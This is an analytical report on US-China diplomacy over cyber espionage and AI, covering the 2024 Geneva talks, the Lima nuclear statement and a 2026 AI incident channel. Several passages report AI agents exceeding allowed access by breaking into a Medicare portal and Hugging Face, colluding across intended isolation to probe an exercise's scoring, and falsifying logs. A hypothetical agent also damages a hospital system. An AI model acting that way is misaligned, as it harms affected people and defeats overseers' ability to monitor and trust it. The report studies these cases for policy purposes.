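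These findings helped justify tariffs, so the administration had a reason to present the evidence strongly. The State Department was more reserved. In July it said it was "monitoring" whether China kept the agreement and might seek further talks (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). Independent analysts also doubted that the improvement had lasted. CNAS (2018), an American research institute, described the threat as "transformed, not diminished" in an analysis that The Strategist also published. It found that China's army had turned towards military tasks, while its civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, appeared to have taken over much of the espionage and often exploited ambiguities in the agreement.

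### Corrections and objections

In its 2016 messages to Moscow, Washington mostly objected to what it believed were deliberate actions by the Russian government. Putin did not need Obama to tell him what the GRU was doing, but he could learn that Washington had noticed and might retaliate. By contrast, Lyndon Johnson's 1967 hotline message about the *Liberty* gave Soviet leaders information that they did not have and could check.

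An objection can still correct a belief about how the other side will react. Before 2014, Chinese officials may have thought that the United States would only complain about stolen trade secrets. The charges and the threatened sanctions gave them reason to reconsider. FireEye thought that Beijing had probably taken these measures more seriously than many Americans did. On that reading, Xi agreed because of the threat, and the 2015 talks gave him a way to avoid sanctions. Obama also threatened Putin, without success, so a threat is not always enough, but the two cases differed in other ways. Xi could give up commercial theft and keep his other spying, and he had his own reasons to rein in the hackers.

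Messages are hardest to write when an incident may or may not have been deliberate. When Washington raised the scanning of state election systems with Moscow, it had not publicly said whether the Russian government was responsible. If criminals had done it, an accusation would have invited Moscow to defend itself instead of looking for them, but a polite request for help would have given the hackers more time if they worked for the GRU.

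The 2015 agreement offered a partial solution, because a government that receives a request for help can investigate and hand over evidence, which is more informative than a denial. But the requesting government may not be able to check the result. After intruders stole the records of nearly 22 million current and former American government employees, Beijing reportedly arrested several hackers. The Christian Science Monitor noted that no public evidence showed that those arrested were responsible.

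## The first US–China AI talks, 2023–2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them. The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, while the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls. That November, the two presidents stated that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI did not resume until 2026.

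### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, California. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had worked to set up AI talks with his Chinese counterpart, according to PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026).

The two governments described the planned talks differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) presents them as a way to address the risks of advanced AI systems and make AI safer. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists them among several areas of "dialogue and cooperation", next to a working group on narcotics, and does not mention safety. It also records Xi's complaint that American export controls seriously hurt China's legitimate interests.

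The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement modest and said the form and substance of the talks remained unclear. The Los Angeles Times later reported that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about a "red phone" for AI emergencies, but neither government mentioned one in public. Because the terms were unclear, each side could leave Woodside thinking it had agreed to the kind of talks it wanted.

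### Geneva, 14 May 2024

Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that it would cover the risks and safety of AI, especially advanced systems, and that they expected an exchange of views but no particular results, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research. CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reports that they also said American policies for protecting technology were "not up for negotiation".

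Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included officials from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. According to a translation by Geopolitechs, he brought officials from the science ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

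The next day, both governments published short summaries. The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) with the official Chinese summary, which CGTN published in English as *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| | American summary | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and "other issues of concern" |
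| Wider aim | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework, with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI |
| Date of next meeting | None | None |

Each government left the other's complaint out of its summary. Both called the discussion constructive, but people who attended or studied it have since disputed this. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, calls the talks "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides had not settled an agenda beforehand. Sullivan is less critical in *China and America must get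 serious about AI Risk* (2026). He concedes that the session produced no significant results but says it identified areas of risk that needed more work.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames the choice of delegates. He says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The official lists only partly support this. A diplomat led the Chinese side, but three of the organisations in his delegation deal with technology, and the two Americans in charge worked on national security and foreign policy. The lists name organisations but do not show how much their officials knew about AI or were allowed to say.

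### Why the Chinese side turned to export controls

Sullivan gave the Los Angeles Times two explanations. First, he said Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap". Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown met the same suspicion in 2026. Second, he said Chinese leaders did not expect artificial general intelligence to matter as much as Americans did, so warnings about losing control of it seemed to have little to do with the AI spreading through their own economy.

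No Chinese participant seems to have published an account of the meeting, so the closest substitute is related commentary by Chinese officials and scholars. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), published the day after the meeting, cites Chinese experts who saw China as open to cooperation and American "hegemony" as an obstacle. Xiao, the Chinese counterpart in a long-running unofficial dialogue with Brookings, wrote in 2026 that when trust is this low, even well-meant offers of cooperation can look like competitive moves. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment rules defined by the United States alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

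These comments fit the first of Sullivan's explanations well, and they are somewhat stronger evidence for it because they come from the Chinese side. But Xiao and Cai were writing two years later and do not speak for the officials who were in Geneva.

A third possibility is that Beijing was bargaining. Singer describes a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures, and says that Washington rejected the idea in 2024. A government hoping for such a deal would have reason to seem unworried about safety, because Washington would then have to offer more. The Americans learned what the Chinese delegation wanted to talk about but not why, since its officials could have said the same things whether they were bargaining, suspected a trap, or thought the danger was science fiction.

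The work Chinese institutions do without American prompting is better evidence of whether they take the danger seriously. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Lab has since built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to Anthropic's. This suggests that at least some people in China take the danger seriously for their own reasons. It does not show that the officials in Geneva were pretending, since opinion in Beijing may have changed after 2024.

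### The statement in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, after Donald Trump won the American election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to address the risks of AI and to develop military AI prudently.

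The Chinese government confirmed all of this, but in two statements. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' first account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but omits AI risk and military AI. About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), that includes both. An American analyst who read only the first account could have wrongly reported that Beijing had refused to endorse half of what the White House announced.

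Each government published a sentence about the Lima meeting, but neither president signed a text. In it, the two leaders affirm, or in the first Chinese version stress, that human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is necessary, which is weaker than promising to maintain it. The sentence does not mention AI, although the context makes the reference clear, and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) specifies human control "instead of AI". Sullivan later described the statement to PBS more strongly, as a policy that neither country would ever hand the decision to an AI.

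The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times overstates it by describing an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the radars and satellites that detect an attack, the software that interprets their data and the links that carry orders. A government could let AI do all of that work and recommend a response, and still say that a human decides. The Russian radar alarm of 1995 began at the detection stage, which the statement would not cover. The presidents also did not define "control". A leader with five minutes to accept or reject a computer's warning of incoming missiles is formally in control, but may have no way to question the warning.

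Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and proposes that Washington and Beijing agree on more detailed limits and bring in Russia, Britain and France, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Nobody can check whether either side is complying. Inspectors would need to see how a launch order passes from sensors to leaders to missile crews, which a nuclear power would be extremely reluctant to show a rival. Even if it did, it could change the software after the inspectors left.

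### What the statement was worth

Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called the agreement a big victory for Biden. Sullivan, who makes the fullest case for that view, writes that Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. He adds that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so Beijing had to separate itself from Moscow to agree with Washington. If he is right, Beijing gave something up to make the statement, and it was not entirely empty talk. But Sullivan helped bring the agreement about and has an interest in stressing how hard it was.

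On a sceptical view, neither government gave up anything it wanted. Six months before Lima, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, said that human control of nuclear weapons "seems a low bar" (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). The United States had already pledged in 2022 to keep a human involved, so it was only repeating its policy. The statement was at least new for Beijing, because China's military had made no such pledge. Even so, hardly any leader wants to let a machine start a nuclear war, and a government that was secretly automating its forces would have endorsed the same statement.

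It is also hard to identify any false belief that the statement corrected. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan how imminent the threat was, he said he did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He was worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about either nuclear weapons or AI. By his account, then, the statement was valuable mainly because it showed that the two governments could reach an agreement in these areas.

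Another reporter noted that China had recently declined to sign a document from a conference in Seoul that ruled out the use of AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether its position had changed. Sullivan said only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now. China may have changed its mind, or it may have objected to something else in the Seoul document. Its earlier refusal suggests that it does not endorse such language automatically, so its agreement in Lima is slightly more informative about its willingness to deal with Washington. The agreement still reveals very little about China's nuclear command system.

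The Geneva talks probably deserve less credit for the statement than they sometimes get. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* presents the statement as a product of the talks. But Sullivan has said in one account that negotiating it took nearly a year, and in another that it took more than a year, so the negotiation must have begun well before the delegations met in May. American officials had also declined to say before the talks whether they would prioritize nuclear weapons there.

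### The unofficial dialogues

Scholars and former officials had been discussing these subjects for years by then. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part, says on Brookings' podcast that it rests on shared interests rather than trust. He argues that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study, so outsiders can do that work for them. Hass adds that progress is uneven, with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then a sudden advance. One result of the dialogue is a 2026 Brookings report on the dangers of AI use by terrorists and other non-state groups.

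The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together leading computer scientists from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua signed a statement proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

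People involved in Track 2 talks say officials drew on them. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes an anonymous participant in a Track 2 meeting in Thailand, who said such talks had made officials on both sides comfortable enough with AI to recommend it to their leaders before Woodside. The participant said former American officials would brief their old colleagues "over a beer" and hope the Chinese did the same. MacCarthy and Schonander write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped prepare the way for the Geneva talks.

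This evidence is plausible but thin. The anonymous participant had a stake in Track 2's success and could only hope that anyone was reporting back in Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Geneva meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's summary supports, so they may not have known much about how the meeting came about. Sullivan considers such talks valuable but credits the Woodside agreement to his own contacts with his Chinese counterpart. Track 2 and Sullivan's contacts could both have contributed.

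The Geneva talks reflect less well on the unofficial dialogues. After five years of meetings between Brookings and Tsinghua, the two delegations still arrived expecting to discuss different things. Chinese scientists had signed a warning about self-improving AI in March, but in May, if the American participants are right, Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as theoretical. The officials may not have heard the scientists' concerns, or they may have heard them and had other priorities. Either way, Americans who relied on Chinese scientists' views to predict Chinese policy would have been wrong.

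### Why the official talks lapsed

Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a far more hands-off view of AI and did not seem particularly interested. He served in the previous administration, so he is not a neutral source, but others describe a similar lack of interest. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI because they saw AI as a race the United States had to win.

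The last formal discussion of AI risk was in Geneva in May 2024. Eight more months passed under Biden without another round, so Trump's election does not explain the whole gap. Two weeks after the Geneva meeting, *Keeping the genie bottled*, by the Chinese scholars Sun and Zhang (2024), called for regular meetings. But the Chinese side wanted to discuss export controls, the Americans had ruled that out, and neither side had much to gain from repeating the first meeting.

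The arrangement was also easy to drop because it had no set date, secretariat or agenda for the new administration to cancel. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned in the week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether Trump would carry out what Biden and Xi had just agreed, he said he had received no assurances.

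## The AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, two years after the Geneva talks. In September they agreed to add a channel for AI incidents. Officials held the first round of the dialogue that month, but as of early December it was unclear whether a second had taken place or whether the channel was working.

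### Why Washington agreed to talk

Two developments in 2026 gave the Trump administration reasons to reconsider its lack of interest in AI talks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought a jump in cyber skills, and criminals who got hold of such a model could threaten both the United States and China. Then agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June and into Hugging Face in July.

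The two presidents decided in mid-May to hold talks, before the break-ins, so the break-ins can't explain that decision. They probably explain why the talks turned to incidents. Mythos Preview appeared a month before the May summit, so it could have influenced the decision, but the timing is only weak evidence that it did. Trump's confidence may also have helped. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump has more room to approve talks because he believes America is ahead.

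The Hugging Face attack showed how hard such an incident can be to interpret. It lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the exercise's scoring worked. A foreign investigator who suspected espionage or theft would probably not have considered that motive.

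### The September talks

At their presidents' meeting in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to launch an AI dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, as part of their regular trade talks. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman confirmed this on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

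Bessent focused on creating the incident channel, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. He said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) adds that earlier talks had covered notices of incidents serious enough to affect national security.

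Putting AI under the trade talks has some advantages. Bessent and He already meet regularly, unlike the delegations in Geneva, and both are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly. But neither man specialises in computer security, and a tariff dispute could now delay the work on AI. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

A government may also not know whom to call about an AI incident. ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead* reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, pointed out that most governments have no AI department. A government reporting a missile test knows that it concerns the other side's defence ministry, but an AI incident might concern a health ministry, the police, an internet regulator or an intelligence agency, and each may assume that another is dealing with it.

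### What the two governments announced

The White House published its account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's passage on AI. The Chinese government published its own account, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), through Xinhua on 26 September.

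| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Is it set up? | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
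| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two texts match each other much more closely than the governments' accounts of Woodside or Geneva did. Some sentences are nearly identical, so officials probably negotiated the wording together. Neither text defines an incident, names the offices that will run the channel or requires anyone to use it.

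The two governments differ most visibly over what to call the technology. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt the term. The difference is mostly harmless, but a duty officer who took the term literally might decide that an ordinary coding agent was outside the channel's scope. The governments could avoid this if they defined incidents by what a system did.

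Trump also made clear that he would not share much. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said America led by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half. In the tests described earlier, published Chinese models trailed American ones by about four to eight months, so he was overestimating the lead unless he was thinking of chips or unreleased models. A dialogue could correct that belief, but race models predict that a president who learns his lead is smaller than he thought may become less willing to slow down for safety.

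### Shenzhen and the claim about military AI

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in charge of them. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

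Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the major achievements of the trip. The agreement is not in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The Chinese account was narrower. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi may have agreed to more in private than his government published, or Bessent may have described a general remark as a military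 commitment.

Bessent's own versions also differ. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". If a Chinese general approved an operation and sent out drones that choose their own targets, the operation would satisfy the second version because a human launched it, but it might break the first. Centrum.cz similarly asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* finds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

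The claim covers far more than the 2024 Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But both governments published the Lima statement, and there is less evidence for this claim. An unwritten understanding could even cause a new misperception. If American officials believe China has accepted a limit and later see it field an autonomous weapon, they may conclude that Beijing broke its word, while Chinese officials may sincerely believe they never agreed to the limit.

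Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that China's military wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there were clear rules on which decisions humans must make. He also thought researchers still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios in the dialogue could be useful and would not require either side to reveal what its weapons can do.

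### Where things stood in early December

The date of the second round kept changing. Greer said on 25 September that officials would meet again within the next month. The White House then promised a meeting by November, and Beijing promised one in November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a round for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade talks.

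It cannot be confirmed that this meeting took place. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, a summary of a South China Morning Post article from early December, said that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. That does not rule out a later meeting on the 27th, possibly by video or between less senior officials.

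Other parts of the relationship moved faster. The two countries' new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Its working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. If officials met about AI that week, they publicised it much less.

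The channel was probably not yet fully working either. At the December forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke said that the two sides should put it into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. His remarks suggest that they had not yet settled these questions.

### A Chinese hospital loses its computers

Kyle Chan told VOA that the channel might be used, for example, if an accidental AI-driven cyberattack shut down a hospital. Suppose an American company's agent is collecting medical data for a customer. At two in the morning in China, early afternoon in Washington, it gets into the network of a large hospital in western China and damages the patient records system. Doctors cannot see which drugs their patients are taking, and ambulances have to go elsewhere.

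The hospital will notice the intrusion first, but its technicians will probably suspect criminals who want a ransom. If the agent falsifies the logs, as the agents at Hugging Face did, the technicians may blame the wrong intruder. The company has better records of what its agent did, but someone has to check them. OpenAI needed a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack and much longer to find the Medicare intrusion. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. Companies would therefore have to monitor agents at work, since tests before release would not catch everything.

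If the company does find out, it has to decide whether to tell anyone. Paul Triolo considers domestic reporting laws necessary. Without them, the company's lawyers might advise it to say nothing until they know how much the hospital could claim in damages. Gong also wants mandatory reporting, and compares AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. A reporting rule would need a deadline, because a report after 84 days, as in the Medicare case, would be useless to a government deciding that night whether it is under attack.

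Washington then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. The suggested thresholds would give different results:

| Proposed threshold | Entry into a health data portal, as in Australia | Hospital shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous agent gets unauthorised access to a system in either country (Triolo) | Report | Report |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably no report | Report |
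| Effect on national security (discussed before the September summit) | Unclear | Unclear |

Triolo's threshold would produce the most notices. This would keep the staff in practice and let each side check whether the other's notices are accurate, as the routine messages between the nuclear risk reduction centres do. But staff could also miss an urgent notice among trivial ones, and a rival learns something about weak networks from every notice. Chan's threshold avoids most of these problems, but officials might then not use the channel until a serious crisis. The governments could combine the two by sending minor cases in a weekly summary and serious ones immediately.

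The national security threshold is the least useful for a duty officer. An incident at one hospital may not seem important enough to qualify until someone suspects a foreign attack, and by then the notice would be late. Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash. Neither would necessarily involve an agent breaking into anything, so Triolo's wording would miss some of the cases Wu raised.

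Each government also has to decide who will operate the channel. Triolo suggests that its technical staff could work at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. In the United States this could be CAISI, which already tests Chinese models. It would need someone on duty at night who reads Chinese, and authority to send a notice without waiting for a minister's approval. In Beijing, the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security could both claim the job. Chinese officials have left American military calls unanswered in several crises, perhaps partly because nobody had permission to speak. A written notice reduces that problem because the officer who receives it only has to pass it on.

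Melanie Sisson would involve the two leaders quickly when an incident affects infrastructure as critical as nuclear command systems, and one hospital probably would not qualify. Even if the agent had entered forty hospitals, the technicians should still send the first notice themselves, because Beijing would hear nothing while a president was being briefed.

The first notice should probably be short. Chinese technicians would need to know when the agent entered, which internet addresses it used, whether the company has stopped it and how to remove anything it left behind, but not how the model works. The company might need the hospital's records to find out what went wrong, and Beijing might not want Americans to see how the hospital's network is built. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information like this.

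### Why Beijing might believe it was an accident

A statement that the intrusion was an accident would not be persuasive on its own, because an attacker could say the same thing. Details that Chinese technicians could check would be more persuasive, such as whether the listed addresses match the hospital's traffic and whether the agent stops when the company promises it will. Damage to American hospitals by the same agent would be even better evidence, because an attacker would have little reason to cause it.

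These checks do not settle whether an incident was an accident or an attack. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is an 80% chance that Washington could supply matching details and stop the agent within an hour after a real accident. After a deliberate attack, there is a 20% chance that it would do the same, perhaps because it only wanted to test a weapon. If Beijing first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely, seeing Washington do both raises its estimate of the chance of an accident to 80%. If Beijing starts at 20%, the same evidence raises its estimate only to 50%, so it would still be in doubt even if everything Washington told it was true.

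The incidents of 2026 may make Beijing less sceptical of an American claim that an AI agent acted without orders than it was of the claim that the bombing of its Belgrade embassy was an accident. Chinese officials now have public examples of American agents breaking into an American-based company's platform and an allied government's portal, so a runaway agent is a more plausible explanation than it was a year earlier. That also makes it easier for a government that did order an attack to use a runaway agent as an excuse.

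If Washington reports the incident before Beijing asks, Chinese officials learn that the Americans volunteered something embarrassing. If Beijing asks first, it may be that nobody in Washington knows the answer yet. The governments could agree on a standard reply for this case, which would confirm that the question has arrived and promise another message by a certain time. Beijing would then know that someone was looking for the answer, although the reply would not prove anything.

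The channel would work less well if the agent ran on a Chinese open-weight model. The Chinese developer would have no record of what the agent did and no way to stop it, because the model would run on someone else's computers. If the agent disrupted a hospital in Ohio, Beijing could truthfully report that it knew nothing, and Washington might take this for evasion. Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, but the developer of an open-weight model may be unable to tell which has happened, or in which country. For such cases, the two governments would need a procedure for tracing the user, more like a police request than an accident report.

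The September texts do not include Russia in the dialogue or the channel. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) records that Trump urged arms control talks between the United States, Russia and China. The three countries' presidents also held a summit in November that ended with calls for fewer nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times. But if a Russian criminal group used an American model against a Chinese hospital, Washington and Beijing could only compare their own evidence. They would need Moscow's help to find the culprits, and the new channel gives them no way to ask for it.

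### Doubts about the arrangement

Trump suspects that China wants to restrain AI to hold America back. "They want to stop our progress," he said after the September summit. The dialogue and the channel do not restrict any company's work, though his suspicion would be a reason to distrust an agreement to slow down. The talks did not delay American policy either. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi.

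Leaked secrets are a more serious worry, particularly in the dialogue. Bessent wants to compare ways of testing advanced models. A test that measures how well a model can attack a power grid could also help a developer train one to do it better. The two sides could limit this risk by discussing how they choose and score tests while keeping the questions and results secret. They would learn less about each other's models, but might still learn whether the other government takes a danger seriously. That would be enough for Sam Bresnick's modest goal of a first conversation about risks.

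The dispute over American chip controls divided the delegations in Geneva and could also spoil these talks. Greer said in September that advanced chips, which he called America's "crown jewels", were again not part of the negotiations. Washington tightened the controls on 16 November, which gave officials in Beijing reason to question why China should help the United States with AI safety that same week.

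Bessent answered that keeping humans involved in military operations has "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported. That is partly reasonable, since two rivals can both want to avoid an accidental war. Xi seems to have accepted a similar view for now. He met Trump warmly three days after the new controls, whereas in August 2022 his government cancelled several sets of talks over a visit to Taiwan. But Beijing may have kept the meeting for the sake of trade, or because it was hosting the summit. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that early results on farm trade could build trust for the harder subjects.

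Chris McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he sees some value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful when tensions rise. That would be easier if officials on both sides had already used it for small incidents. If they first use it during a serious one, each government may still be deciding whether the other has attacked it.
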